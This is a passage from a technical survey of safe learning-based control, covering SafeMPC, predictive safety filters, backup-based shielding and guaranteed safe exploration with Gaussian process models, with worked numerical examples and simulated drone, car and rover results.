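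These errors form a box around the predicted state. SafeMPC encloses the box in an ellipsoid and adds that ellipsoid to the ellipsoid AQAᵀ. The sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so SafeMPC encloses the sum in another one. Each enclosure adds states that the system cannot reach. In two dimensions, for example, the smallest circle around a square with half-width 0.1 has a radius of 0.14.

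The 2019 version offers an alternative that also uses the slope of the GP's prediction, instead of treating g as constant across the ellipsoid. This is often less cautious, and it replaces L_g, a property of the unknown function, with constants of h, μ_n and σ_n, functions that a computer can evaluate anywhere without an experiment.

Repeating the calculation T times gives a chain of ellipsoids, one for each step of the plan. The repetition adds no failure probability, because every ellipsoid is correct if the confidence band contains g everywhere.

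### How fast the uncertainty grows

In one dimension, an ellipsoid is an interval with a centre and a radius r. Suppose the engineer's model is h(x,u) = x + u, but the true system also drifts away from the target by g(x) = 0.2x. The action must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so the system is lost beyond x = 2.5, where the drift exceeds the strongest push. The terminal set runs from −1 to 1, and the backup policy u = −0.4x keeps the system inside it. For simplicity, suppose the GP predicts g exactly but still has the same half-width w at every state. With L_g = 0.2, the radius grows at each step to

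r' = r + 0.2r + w = 1.2r + w.

It starts at zero because the controller knows the present state. With w = 0.1, it is 0.54 after 4 steps, 0.99 after 6 and 1.29 after 7. After 7 steps the interval is wider than the terminal set, so the controller cannot certify a 7-step plan from any starting point. The longest plan it can certify has 6 steps, or 8 if w is halved to 0.05.

The farthest state with a certified return is the one from which the system, pushing inwards as hard as it can, just gets its whole interval into the terminal set by the end of the longest plan:

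| Half-width w | Longest plan the controller can certify | Farthest state with a certified return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 steps | 1.21 |
| 0.1 | 6 steps | 1.67 |
| 0.05 | 8 steps | 1.96 |
| 0.025 | 12 steps | 2.22 |

The terminal set has a half-width of 1 in every row. The implicit safe set grows because a better model leaves more room at the end of each plan and permits longer plans. Plan length matters a good deal, since with w = 0.1, one-step plans would certify a return only out to a half-width of 1.17.

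In a real system, w is small near the data and large elsewhere. A return through familiar states can therefore take more steps than one through unfamiliar states, and a horizon that suits a well-trained model may be too long at the start of learning. On a simulated pendulum, Koller and colleagues found that a horizon of four steps worked best and five made the learner too cautious.

These plans fix every action in advance, although the controller will measure where the system goes and can correct its course. SafeMPC includes these corrections in the plan by setting the action at each step to k + K(x − p), a planned action k plus a correction proportional to the distance from the planned centre. In the example, K = −0.3 reduces the growth factor from 1.2 to 0.9, and with w = 0.1 the radius then stays below 1 for a plan of any length. But the corrections use part of the available push. At a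 radius of 0.5 they can require 0.15, which leaves only 0.35 for the planned action. Koller and colleagues choose K in advance and optimise only k, because optimising both appeared numerically difficult.

### Planning, and what to do when planning fails

A plan is acceptable if every ellipsoid lies within the state constraints, every possible action lies within the actuator limits, and the last ellipsoid lies inside the terminal set. For a constraint of the form aᵀx ≤ b, the check is a single formula:

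aᵀp + √(aᵀQa) ≤ b.

The square root is how far the ellipsoid extends towards the constraint. If the pendulum must stay below 45° and the planned centre is at 38°, an ellipsoid that extends 5° in angle passes and one that extends 8° fails.

Subject to these checks, the controller can optimise anything, such as progress on a task or the amount of information it will gain. But the optimisation may fail. There may be no acceptable plan, or the solver may miss one, since the problem is nonconvex and solvers can get stuck. SafeMPC therefore always keeps a stored plan, which at the start consists of the backup policy repeated T times. At every step it does the following:

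1. Look for an acceptable plan of T steps from the present state.
2. If the solver finds one, store it in place of the old plan.
3. If not, delete the action already taken from the old plan and add the backup policy at the end.
4. Apply the first action of the stored plan, record the result and update the GP.

Suppose T is 4 and the solver finds a plan at time 10. The plan covers the actions at times 10 to 13 and brings the system into the terminal set at time 14. If the solver fails at times 11, 12 and 13, the system carries out the rest of the plan. From time 14, the backup policy controls the system until the solver succeeds again.

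The safety proof assumes that the confidence band contains the true dynamics, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. It then shows by induction over time that at every step, following the stored plan and then the backup policy forever would keep the system within its constraints.

This is true at the start because the system is in the terminal set and the stored plan is the backup policy. Suppose it is true at time t. If the solver finds a new plan at time t + 1, its ellipsoids contain the system's true path and satisfy the constraints, and the last one lies in the terminal set, so the claim holds for the new plan. If the solver fails, the system is still on the path covered by the old plan, the rest of which was already safe. The claim therefore holds at every step, and since the system always applies the first action of a plan with this property, it never violates a constraint.

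The proof doesn't require the planning problem to have a solution at every step. Ordinary robust MPC requires a proof that it does, which is hard to give for a nonlinear learned model. If the solver in SafeMPC stops too often without finding a solution, the system becomes overly cautious but stays safe. A model update cannot invalidate the stored plan, because the plan's ellipsoids were computed from an earlier band that also contained the true dynamics.

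The 2018 version requires the terminal set to be invariant under the backup policy. The 2019 version requires only that the backup policy, started anywhere in the terminal set, never violates a constraint. The car may then briefly drift out of the middle of the lane, as long as it stays on the road. Both versions assume that the controller has the exact current state when it plans. If sensors measure the state only to within a known error, the first ellipsoid can be made large enough to cover that error, but this makes every later ellipsoid larger too.

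### Two plans with one first action

A backup trajectory is a poor basis for choosing what the system should do next. Its ellipsoids are wide because they have to cover the worst case, whereas a good estimate of future performance should reflect what will probably happen. The trajectory can also be too short. A racing car can brake to a modest speed fairly quickly, but the controller has to predict much further ahead to determine how the car's line into a bend affects its speed afterwards.

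SafeMPC therefore plans a second, performance trajectory, which uses an ordinary probabilistic prediction and can be longer than the backup trajectory. Koller and colleagues show with a small example why the two trajectories can't always be combined by finding the best-performing action first and then applying the safe action closest to it.

An agent starts at 0 on the integer line and can move by −1, 0 or 1 at each step. Negative positions are unsafe. The cost is −2 at position −1, −1 at position 1, and zero everywhere else. The lowest-cost action is to move to −1, which is unsafe. The closest safe action is to stay at 0, so the agent stays. It faces the same choice at every later step and remains at 0 forever, although position 1 is safe and has a lower cost. The agent gets stuck because actions that are close together can have very different consequences.

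SafeMPC instead optimises both trajectories together and requires them to share their first action. It searches for the action with the best predicted performance among those that still allow a safe return. On the integer line, an agent that plans one step ahead now moves to 1, because −1 is no longer available and 1 is better than 0.

However, sharing only the first action does not solve the problem for every horizon. Suppose the agent looks three steps ahead without discounting, and only the backup trajectory has to obey the constraints. Moving to 1 and staying there has a total cost of −3. Waiting at 0 for one step and spending the next two at −1 has a lower total cost, −4, and the first action of that plan is safe. So the agent waits, makes the same plan at the next step, and never leaves 0. The formulation allows the trajectories to share more than one action, and in this example sharing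 all three would lead the agent to 1. The performance trajectory could also be required to obey the constraints, at least approximately.

### Filtering the actions of any learner

The test for a way back doesn't depend on where the proposed action came from. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, separated it from the learner altogether. At every step, some learning algorithm proposes an action, and their controller solves

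minimise ‖u_proposed − u₀‖,

where u₀ is the first action of an acceptable backup trajectory. If such a trajectory can begin with the proposed action, that action goes through unchanged. Otherwise the system receives the closest action that keeps a way back open. If the problem has no solution, the system follows the last plan and then the backup policy, as in SafeMPC. The proposals can come from any reinforcement learning method, or from a human driver.

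This version is for linear systems with a bounded disturbance, which can include the error of a linear model. It represents uncertainty as a tube of constant width around the planned path. With K = −0.3 and w = 0.1, the one-dimensional example would need a tube with a half-width of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. The radius approaches this limit in a very long plan, but here the controller has to allow for it from the first step. If the terminal set had a half-width of 1, the planned path would have to end at a single point. In exchange, the planning problem is only a quadratic program when the constraints and terminal set are flat-sided.

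Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated mass on a spring, with a model whose parameters were 20% wrong. The learner pushed the mass back and forth to collect informative data, which would have violated the constraints within the first few steps without the filter. The filter kept the mass within the constraints and changed the learner's actions only near the edge of the safe set. However, they computed the tube from 600 measurements sampled uniformly from the true system, which a learner starting from a small seed would not have.

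Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, extended the filter to nonlinear models learned from data. The controller plans a single path using the average model and tightens the constraints along it. A limit b at the present becomes (1 − ε_i)b after i steps, where

ε_i = ε(1 − √ρ^i)/(1 − √ρ).

Here ε is the fraction by which the limit tightens after one step, and ρ, which is less than 1, describes how quickly some controller could correct a deviation from the path. With ε = 0.05 and √ρ = 0.8, a limit of 45° becomes 42.75° after one step and never falls below 33.75°. The margin levels off, as the radius does with a growth factor of 0.9, because corrections shrink old errors as new ones arrive. The proof only requires that such a controller exists, so nobody has to build it.

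A single value of ε for the whole state space would have to cover the model's worst errors. The filter therefore also requires the model's error at every planned state and action to be small enough for the chosen tightening. It checks this condition along each plan, which avoids mapping the trusted region again after every model update. When planning fails, the filter plans again from the actual state with a horizon one step shorter, instead of replaying its old actions. The proof shows that such a plan exists with the required probability.

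Wabersich and Zeilinger demonstrated this filter on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, twice as many as engineers have handled in practice with grid-based reachability analysis. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to when the computation takes place. Reachability analysis does nearly all of it on the grid in advance, then only looks up a value at each step. A predictive filter needs only a small terminal set in advance but must solve a planning problem at every step, and this problem is nonconvex for nonlinear dynamics.

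A filter that picks the closest safe action has the weakness shown in the integer-line example. Koller and colleagues warn that a learner that doesn't account for the filter may keep pushing towards the constraints and make the system oscillate, much like the first quadrotor flight, in which control switched rapidly between the learner and the backup policy. Joint planning is therefore better when the task is known and has a cost function that a planner can use. The filter suits tasks where the reward is available only through trials, and learners whose internals nobody wants to change.

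### When the backup manoeuvre is fixed

Some filters simplify the search further by using one fixed backup policy instead of optimising the way back. In model predictive shielding, the controller simulates the proposed action for one time step and the backup policy after that. If the simulated system reaches the terminal set without violating a constraint, the controller applies the proposed action. Otherwise it switches to the backup policy immediately.

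Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, point out that this test can reject safe behaviour. It checks only whether the system could turn back after one step, but the proposed course might be safe if the system followed it for longer before turning back. A method called gatekeeper tests many switching times and accepts the course if any of them leads to safety. It therefore accepts every state that shielding accepts, and sometimes more.

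In one simulation, a robot had to get through a corridor that an obstacle of the same width repeatedly swept, moving faster than the robot could, but the robot could hide in a side pocket. With shielding, it retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never reached its goal, and its own controller ran for 55.3% of the steps. With gatekeeper, it hid once, left the pocket when it could still return later, and reached the goal, with its own controller running for 87.5% of the steps. These percentages are averages over five trials with known dynamics. With a learned model, uncertainty would grow during the longer stretch before the switch, as it does in the one-dimensional example, so late switching times would often fail the test until the model improved.

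This problem is smaller for SafeMPC because it optimises the entire return, and the early part of a plan can lead further outwards. But the system must be back in the terminal set within T steps, so SafeMPC treats a state as unsafe if every safe return from it takes longer.

### Enlarging the terminal set

A larger terminal set makes it easier for plans to end safely. In the one-dimensional example with w = 0.1, raising the set's half-width from 1 to 1.5 allows plans of 7 steps instead of 6. The farthest state with a certified return is then at 1.86 instead of 1.67.

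One way to enlarge the safe set is to add states from which the controller has already found a way back. A new plan may end in such a state, because the system can then follow the old path back. Rosolia and Borrelli similarly built terminal sets from past data for linear systems that repeat a task. Wabersich and Zeilinger add the whole convex hull of the states with a known way back, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all.

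This works because plans for a linear system can be averaged. If the controller has found plans that return the system from states a and b, it can return from the state halfway between them by applying the average of the two plans at every step. The averaged actions lead to averaged states, and if both plans satisfy a convex constraint, so does their average. The same argument covers any other weighted average of known returns. The linear filter can add planned states to the terminal set as well as visited ones, so the set can extend to states the system has never visited. In the simulation of a mass on a spring, the terminal set started as a single planned state plus the tube around it and covered a significant part of the state space after 115 steps.

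This enlargement requires no improvement in the model. In the one-dimensional example, once the controller has found returns from 1.67 and −1.67, everything between them can become the terminal set. Plans can then have 8 steps, and the farthest state with a certified return moves to 1.92. Repeating the procedure moves this limit closer and closer to 2 but never past it, because at x = 2 the worst plausible drift, 0.2 × 2 + 0.1, equals the strongest push. Only new data can raise the limit further, for example to 2.25 if w is halved.

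The averaging argument fails for nonlinear systems, because averaged actions do not lead to averaged states. It also fails for constraints that are not convex. For example, the average of two safe positions on either side of a pillar can be inside the pillar. In these cases the controller can still reuse individual return trajectories, but showing that the states around them are also safe requires another argument, such as a Lipschitz bound.

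The other way is to recompute the terminal set with a better model. Koller and colleagues suggest that the Lyapunov methods for learning a region of attraction could supply it, once a flat-sided set is fitted inside the region. The two approaches combine well because the slow computation that certifies a whole set can run in the background while short plans let the system explore beyond the latest certified set and collect data for the next one. When a new terminal set is ready, the controller has to keep the old backup policy until it has found a plan that ends in the new set, because its stored plan still ends in the old one.

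SafeMPC's experiments skipped this step and kept the terminal set fixed. Koller and colleagues derived that set from the pendulum's true region of attraction, which an engineer would not know for an unknown system. The experiments therefore show how far plans can extend a given terminal set, but not how well the system would explore with one it had learned.

A growing explicit terminal set can also be used to warn the learner before the safety filter changes its actions, which the implicit safe set does not do. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest telling the learner where the explicit set's boundary is, so that it can avoid the boundary and the oscillation caused by repeatedly running into it.

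### Return trajectories in continuous time

SafeMPC checks the state only at separate time steps, so a fast vehicle could clip an obstacle between checks. *Safe Learning-based Predictive Control from Efficient Reachability* (Cao and Coogan, 2023) presents a version for continuous time. It represents the possible states as a box and calculates how the box's lower and upper corners move. For example, if a faster wind always pushes a drone further to the right, the box's right-hand edge moves with the fastest plausible wind and its left-hand edge with the slowest. Similar rules for each variable give one differential equation with twice as many variables as the original system, and solving it once gives a moving box that contains every plausible path.

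This avoids SafeMPC's linearisation and the Lipschitz margins that go with it, which Cao and Coogan consider a source of excessive caution. But an engineer has to find suitable rules for the corners, and the rules differ from system to system.

Their controller first looks for a plan that reaches the goal safely under every plausible model. If it finds one, it carries out the whole plan and stops. Otherwise it looks for an informative trajectory that returns to the safe set, takes its first action, and then tries again to find a plan to the goal. If it finds no such trajectory either, it follows its previous plan, as SafeMPC does. The goal can lie far outside the safe set, so the plan that reaches it need not return there.

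They tested the method in simulation on a four-variable model of a car on a partly icy road and a six-variable model of a drone in an unknown wind. At first, the car could not certify a route to its goal. It explored for a few steps, learned how slippery the road was, and then found a route. The boxes in the theory are valid at every instant, but the program checked for collisions at only six or seven moments between control steps, so it could miss a very brief collision. The confidence band extended three standard deviations on either side, a fixed choice like β = 2 in earlier experiments.

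Speed is a bigger obstacle to practical use. Computing one action took about 18 minutes on a single processor core, while the simulated car acted every 0.05 seconds. About 60% of that time was spent evaluating the GP, which could be split across several processors, but the whole computation would have to be more than 20,000 times faster to run in real time.

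## Choosing measurements and proving that exploration is complete

The safety proofs for SafeMPC and the predictive filters set no minimum on what the system must learn, so a drone could meet their guarantees by hovering over its starting point forever. A guarantee of exploration adds a limit on how long the learner can keep collecting data, and ensures that it stops only when it has certified everything it could safely have certified, up to a chosen accuracy. If a robot then stops short of its goal, the engineer knows that more careful exploration would not have found a safe route. The 2017 Lyapunov method already had a guarantee of this kind, measured against an oracle, but it didn't account for steering the system to each measurement.

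### Measuring where the safe set could grow

A learner that always tries the certified setting that looks best can get stuck, because it may keep measuring a good setting in the middle of the safe set and never test the edge, even when a better setting lies beyond it. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, therefore uses some of its trials on expanders, which are certified settings whose measurement could enlarge the safe set.

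Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, the Lipschitz constant is 2, and the performance of some certified setting lies between 0.6 and 1.0. The lower value certifies every setting within (0.6 − 0.5)/2 = 0.05 of it. A performance of 1.0 would certify every setting within 0.25. Measuring this setting might therefore enlarge the safe set if the nearest uncertified setting is 0.1 away, but no plausible result could do so if the nearest one is 0.3 away.

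In each round, SafeOpt tries the setting with the widest interval among the expanders and the settings that might still be the best. It stops when all these intervals are narrower than a tolerance ε. With high probability, it has then tried nothing unsafe and found a setting within ε of the best one reachable from its seed by such steps. The proof covers a finite list of settings, and its upper bound on the number of trials grows with the length of the list.

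An engineer can change a controller's settings freely between trials, but a robot cannot jump from one state to another. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause dealt with this in 2016 for finite decision processes in which every action has a known, certain outcome and only the safety of the states is unknown. A new state joins the safe set if it passes three tests:

- The measurements and the Lipschitz constant show that the state itself is safe.
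- A path of safe states leads to it from the current safe set.
- A path of safe states leads back.

The return test works backwards from the old safe set. It accepts the states from which one action leads into that set, then the states from which one action leads to those, and so on. Suppose a rover on a ledge has established that three cells below, B, C and D, are level enough to drive on. It can drop from the ledge to B but can't climb back. If it can drive from B through C to D, and a ramp leads from D up to the ledge, the test accepts D, then C, then B. If the ramp is too steep to climb, the test accepts none of the three cells, although each is harmless in itself.

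### Unknown obstacles and known dynamics

*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) extended the guarantee to continuous systems. The robot's dynamics are known, but the constraint q(x) ≥ 0, which might describe the outlines of obstacles, is not. A GP gives a lower bound l_n(x) and an upper bound u_n(x) on q. The pessimistic set contains the states where l_n is at least zero, and the optimistic set contains those where u_n is at least ε.

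The learner looks for a trajectory that starts in the safe seed, stays in the pessimistic set and returns to the seed within a fixed time. The trajectory must also pass through a state where u_n − l_n is at least ε. The robot takes a measurement there, updates the GP and searches again, until no such trajectory exists. Any state that is uncertain enough will do, whereas earlier methods had to measure at the most uncertain state, which might be far away.

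The search must end because every measurement uses up part of a limited supply of information. Scale the kernel so that the standard deviation before any data is at most 1. A measurement where the standard deviation is σ_n yields ½ ln(1 + σ_n²/σ²) of information. If the full width of the band, 2β_nσ_n, is at least ε, this is at least ε² ln(1 + σ⁻²)/(8β_n²). All n measurements together cannot yield more than γ_n, so

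n ≤ 8β_n²γ_n / (ε² ln(1 + σ⁻²)).

If β_n²γ_n grows more slowly than n, only finitely many n satisfy this. The bound also avoids a weakness of the earlier proofs, whose bounds depended on how finely the state space was divided.

The bound can be very loose. Take a straight line through the origin with an unknown slope between −1 and 1, on inputs from −1 to 1, with σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and β_n from Abbasi-Yadkori's theorem. For ε = 0.5, the bound is 1,084 measurements, but a learner that measures repeatedly at the input 1 needs only 4. For ε = 0.25, the numbers are about 5,300 and 14. The bound proves that exploration ends and shows how the number of measurements scales, but it is a poor estimate of how many experiments to plan for.

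Exploration is complete when the learner stops, because it cannot stop while some optimistic trajectory leads out to an uncertified state and back. On its way out, such a trajectory leaves the pessimistic set at some point. At that point, l_n is zero, and u_n is at least ε because the trajectory is optimistic. The width there is therefore at least ε, so the learner must measure there instead of stopping.

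This argument works only if the robot can visit that point and return. A pendulum that can rotate only anticlockwise fails this condition. To learn about an obstacle ahead, it must approach the edge of its certified set, but it can't then reverse. No algorithm can safely explore such a system completely, and the theorem excludes it. Cars, wheeled robots and drones generally satisfy the condition.

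SageMPC, the practical version, plans each measurement from where the last one ended, without first returning to the seed. Prajapat and colleagues tested it on a simulated wheeled robot, four times in each of ten random environments. It explored everything that could be explored safely, without collisions, and finished sooner than a version that returned to the seed every time. Giving it the Lipschitz constant of q made it faster still, because it could then measure only near the boundary. The band extended only about 1.7 standard deviations on either side of the prediction, so these runs did not test the theorem's safety guarantee.

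### Exploring a set of policies

If the dynamics are unknown as well, the learner cannot promise to visit any particular state. It can only choose which policy to run. In 2025, Prajapat and colleagues therefore defined complete exploration in terms of policies. They consider policies that run for H steps and end in a certified terminal set, and sort them into three sets:

- A pessimistic policy respects the constraints and ends in the terminal set under every plausible model.
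- A true policy does so under the actual dynamics.
- An optimistic policy does so under at least one plausible model.

If the confidence band is valid, the pessimistic policies are a subset of the true ones, which are a subset of the optimistic ones. Policies in all three sets must also withstand every disturbance up to a known size.

A car with grip coefficient c can hold a bend of radius 50 m at speeds up to √(c × 9.81 × 50) metres per second. If the model allows any c between 0.6 and 0.9, the pessimistic policies take the bend at up to 17.2 m/s and the optimistic ones at up to 21.0 m/s. If c is 0.8, the true limit is 19.8 m/s. Once data have narrowed c to between 0.75 and 0.85, the pessimistic and optimistic limits are 19.2 and 20.4 m/s. The learner can compute these two limits at every stage, but not the true limit between them.

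Exploration is complete when the pessimistic set contains every policy that keeps a margin of ε from all constraints under the true dynamics. The guarantee covers only policies connected to those already certified by a continuous path of safe policies, because a learner could reach the others only by risking an unsafe policy.

In each round, the learner looks for a policy that is safe under every plausible model and informative under at least one. A policy is informative under a model if the model predicts that the system will pass through a state and action where the band is at least ε_d wide. The learner runs the policy to the end, adds all the measurements to the GP and starts the next round. If no policy qualifies, exploration is over.

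### Why missing the target is informative

The second half of this rule leads to informative measurements even though the optimistic model is probably wrong and the system may never reach its target state. Suppose one plausible model predicts that a drone will drift 3 m downwind, into air where its dynamics are uncertain, but the drone drifts only 2.5 m. Ignoring noise, the predicted and actual paths started at the same state and followed the same policy, so they can have separated only because the model's prediction was wrong at some step. A valid band limits that error to the band's width. If the band had been narrow everywhere along the drone's path, the drone would have ended up close to its target. So the drone either arrived near the uncertain place or passed through other uncertain places and took measurements there.

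The proof makes this precise by contradiction. Suppose the band is narrower than ε_c everywhere along the actual path. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics under the policy, L_w that of the band's width, and η̄ the largest possible disturbance. After h steps, the two paths are then less than

(ε_c + η̄) Σ (L + L_w)^k, summed over k = 0, …, h − 1,

apart. The width changes by at most L_w per unit of distance, so the learner can choose an ε_d large enough to allow for this gap:

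ε_d = ε_c + L_w(ε_c + η̄) Σ (L + L_w)^k, summed over the whole plan.

The width at the target is at least ε_d, so at the same step on the actual path it is at least ε_c, which contradicts the assumption. Every round therefore yields at least one measurement where the width was ε_c or more.

Long plans can make ε_d much larger than ε_c. With no noise, L = 1, L_w = 0.1 and ε_c = 0.01, ε_d is 0.026 for a plan of 10 steps but 0.17 for one of 30. With the 30-step plan, the learner has to aim for places 17 times as uncertain as the measurement it is sure to get, and it stops once no such places are left. If L + L_w is greater than 1, the ratio of ε_d to ε_c grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Corrections built into the policy can slow or stop this growth, as they do in SafeMPC.

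An earlier predictive controller with an exploration guarantee instead planned for the worst-case amount of information. According to Prajapat and colleagues, it could therefore guarantee less when the model was more uncertain, which is when a learner most needs data.

### The finite-time theorem

Besides the usual Lipschitz constants and norm bounds, the theorem needs bounded noise and a β_n²γ_n that grows more slowly than n. It also makes three assumptions about the terminal set:

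- It never shrinks as data arrive.
- A known policy keeps the system inside it, with a margin of ε, under every plausible model and disturbance.
- Under each plausible model, some policy can steer the system from any state in the set to any other within ΔH steps, without leaving the set.

The system must be steerable within the terminal set because it may end a round in one part of the set while the next policy starts in another. Each plan therefore has H_c = H + ΔH steps. The system need not be steerable outside the terminal set, which can be a small region around a hovering drone and need not grow. Prajapat and colleagues suggest drawing random models from the GP and finding one Lyapunov function that works for all of them.

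Let n* be the largest number of rounds that satisfies

n*/(β²γ) ≤ C/ε_c², with C = 8H_c / ln(1 + H_cσ⁻²),

where β and γ are the values after n* rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system never violates a constraint, and exploration is complete after at most n* rounds, or n*H_c time steps. The tolerance ε can be as small as the engineer likes, down to a floor set by the noise.

Halving ε_c increases n* at least fourfold. Longer plans also increase n* because they increase C, which, with σ = 0.1, is 1.7 for one-step plans and 30 for 30-step plans. The GP is updated only after a plan ends, so the 30 measurements may be largely redundant, and the proof relies on only one of them being informative.

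The proof of completeness resembles the one for obstacles. When the search fails, every certified policy runs only through states where the model is accurate. If an optimistic policy is not certified but differs only slightly from one that is, all plausible models predict paths for it that are within ε/2 of each other. Under one of these models, the path keeps a margin of ε/2 from the constraints, so the policy is safe under all of them. It should then have been certified already, which is a contradiction.

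### Stopping when the task is good enough

SageDynX, the reward-seeking variant, learns only as much about the dynamics as the task requires. A racing car, for example, does not need to know its grip at every speed on every surface. SageDynX solves an optimistic and a pessimistic planning problem. The optimistic one finds the highest reward that any policy could earn under any plausible model, starting anywhere in the terminal set. The pessimistic one finds the certified policy with the best guaranteed reward, which is the reward under the GP's mean prediction minus a penalty for uncertainty along the trajectory. SageDynX stops exploring when the two values are close enough.

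In the bend example, the limits after learning were 19.2 and 20.4 m/s. If the engineer can accept losing 1.2 m/s, the car can stop exploring, even though its estimate of the grip is still inexact and it may have no data on the gravel beside the track.

While the gap is too large, SageDynX looks for a policy that is safe under all models and informative under at least one, preferably one that stays close to the optimistic path. It follows this policy only until it collects an informative measurement, then updates the GP and plans again from the current state. If no informative plan exists from that state, the system returns to the terminal set and searches again, though Prajapat and colleagues say this typically doesn't happen in practice.

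SageDynX has the same safety guarantee and the same limit n*. Its final policy's reward is within Kε of the best possible for any connected policy with a margin of ε, where K is a constant. This result also assumes that the model is already accurate to ε_c inside the terminal set. It covers rewards over H steps only, so a policy that is nearly optimal over those steps could leave the car safe but badly placed for the next bend.

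### Simulated drones and racing cars

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on two simulated tasks. In one, a drone with six state variables and two thrust commands followed a heart-shaped path despite unknown aerodynamic forces. In the other, a car with four state variables followed a reference path round a track. They compared SageDynX with a controller that never learned and with a two-stage controller that explored first and then pursued the task, much like ActSafe, a method for tasks with resets. They measured regret as the distance, summed over time, from the position of a controller that knew the true dynamics. SageDynX's regret, averaged over ten random seeds, was about an order of magnitude lower than either alternative's. Computing one control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time use.

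Part of this advantage comes from the alternatives chosen for comparison. The two-stage controller spent its first 500 steps (for the drone) or 1,000 steps (for the car) exploring, and all of that counted as regret. Neither alternative learned from data collected during the task. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much SageDynX gains by seeking out informative states.

The simulations also approximated planning under all plausible models by drawing a finite number of models from the GP and finding one sequence of actions that is safe under every sampled model. This is less cautious than using SafeMPC's ellipsoids, because each sampled model keeps the same error throughout the plan, while the ellipsoids allow the model's error to take its worst value independently at every step.

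Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, worked out when this is sound. With probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of N sampled models is within ε of the true dynamics everywhere if

N ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − e^−(C_D + φ(ε))).

C_D bounds the distance, in the RKHS norm, between the true function and the GP's prediction, and φ(ε) grows as ε shrinks. For δ = 0.05, the planner needs 546 models if C_D + φ(ε) is 5, and about 81,000 if it is 10. The planner also has to keep a margin around each sampled path to cover the remaining error.

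The SageDynX simulations omitted this margin and used a number of samples tuned until the constraints held. A further pendulum test started the GP with 27 measurements spread over the whole permitted region, including many that a learner confined to a small seed could not have collected. The simulations show that the algorithm is fast and effective, but the safety theorem does not cover them.

### How many measurements are unavoidable

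A better rule for choosing measurements could not avoid all of this cost. Prajapat and colleagues prove that any algorithm with a comparable guarantee of near-optimal reward needs, up to constant factors, at least

(σ²/ε²) (ln(B/ε))^(n_x/2)

measurements for the squared exponential kernel and

(σ²/ε²) (B/ε)^(n_x/ν)

for a Matérn kernel. Here n_x is the number of state variables, and ν describes how smooth the Matérn functions are. The proof uses a special case in which the next state depends only on the action and the reward is the state itself. Learning the dynamics then amounts to finding the maximum of an unknown function from noisy values, for which Scarlett and colleagues had already proved such bounds in 2017. No constraint matters in this special case, so the lower bound leaves out any extra measurements that safety requires.

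For the squared exponential kernel, SageDynX needs at most about (1/ε²)(ln(1/ε))^(2n_x), which matches the lower bound up to powers of a logarithm. For Matérn kernels the gap is larger. With d inputs, the best known limit on γ_n grows roughly as n^(d/(2ν + d)), and β_n² grows about as fast as γ_n. The theorem then gives an upper bound of about ε^(−2(2ν + d)/(2ν − d)). With two dimensions, ν = 2.5 and all constants set to 1, the formulas give:

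| Kernel | Tolerance ε | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 0.1 | 230 | 2,800 |
| Squared exponential | 0.01 | 46,000 | 4.5 million |
| Matérn | 0.1 | 630 | 46,000 |
| Matérn | 0.01 | 400,000 | 2.2 billion |

These entries show how fast the number of measurements grows, but they are not forecasts, because the true constants could change every entry. Even for the squared exponential kernel, a logarithmic gap amounts to a factor of about 100 at the finer tolerance, and the factor would be nearly 10,000 with four state variables.

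The upper bound for Matérn kernels disappears if ν is d/2 or less, because this limit then no longer shows that β_n²γ_n grows more slowly than n. A GP whose inputs are the car's four state variables and two actions has d = 6, so it would need ν above 3, but engineers most often choose 1.5 or 2.5.

### When actions have random outcomes

SageDynX treats noise as a disturbance of limited size and plans for the worst case. This works for small disturbances, but a rover on sand may slide into the next cell. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) adapts the arrival and return tests from the 2016 method to such systems. It assumes that the probabilities of each action's outcomes are known but that the safety of the states is unknown.

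The return test now has to account for every possible slip. Suppose that from cell X, an action takes the rover back to the safe set with probability 0.7 and into cell Y with probability 0.3. Y is harmless, but the rover can't leave it. The first pass keeps every state with an action that has some chance of moving the rover closer to the safe set and no chance of landing it anywhere unsafe. This keeps X and removes Y. The second pass allows landings only in the remaining states, so it removes X too. The passes continue until nothing changes. From any remaining state, the rover always has an action that might bring it closer and cannot strand it, so it eventually returns with probability 1, though the number of steps can't be known in advance.

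A new state passes the arrival test if some action from the safe set might reach it and every other outcome of that action also passes the return test. The algorithm chooses a measurement by finding a state near the goal that is safe only under optimistic assumptions, then measuring at a certified state where the model is still uncertain and the result could help certify the state near the goal.

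Shinde and colleagues compared their algorithm with GoOSE, a goal-directed successor to the 2016 method, in 80 simulated trials on grids. The rover moved as intended 35% of the time and slipped diagonally otherwise. GoOSE ignores slips when it plans. The researchers let it check the safety of each intended move first, but it still entered an unsafe state in 65% of trials and reached the goal in 35%. The new algorithm reached the goal in every trial without a safety violation.

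The version for continuous spaces drops the return test because tracking the necessary sets would take too much computation. It only requires the whole range of likely landing points to be safe with high confidence, so the rover can get stuck. In 425 runs, it reached the goal 70% of the time and violated the safety limit 7% of the time, while the adapted GoOSE reached the goal 42% of the time and violated the limit 50% of the time. A variant that narrowed the confidence band by 1% whenever it ran out of targets reached the goal in 88% of runs but violated the limit in 10%.

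The continuous version also controlled a simulated robot arm that had to push through one or two rows of containers of unknown weight without tipping any of them too far. The algorithm treated the unknown effects of contact as random. When it assumed more randomness, the arm reached the other side in 76% of 55 trials and never tipped a container past the limit. When it assumed slightly less, the arm succeeded in 82% of trials but tipped a container too far in 4%. A real arm then pushed through two arrangements of weighted cans without exceeding the limit, while a controller that headed straight for the goal knocked cans over.

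## Enlarging a set of safe policies

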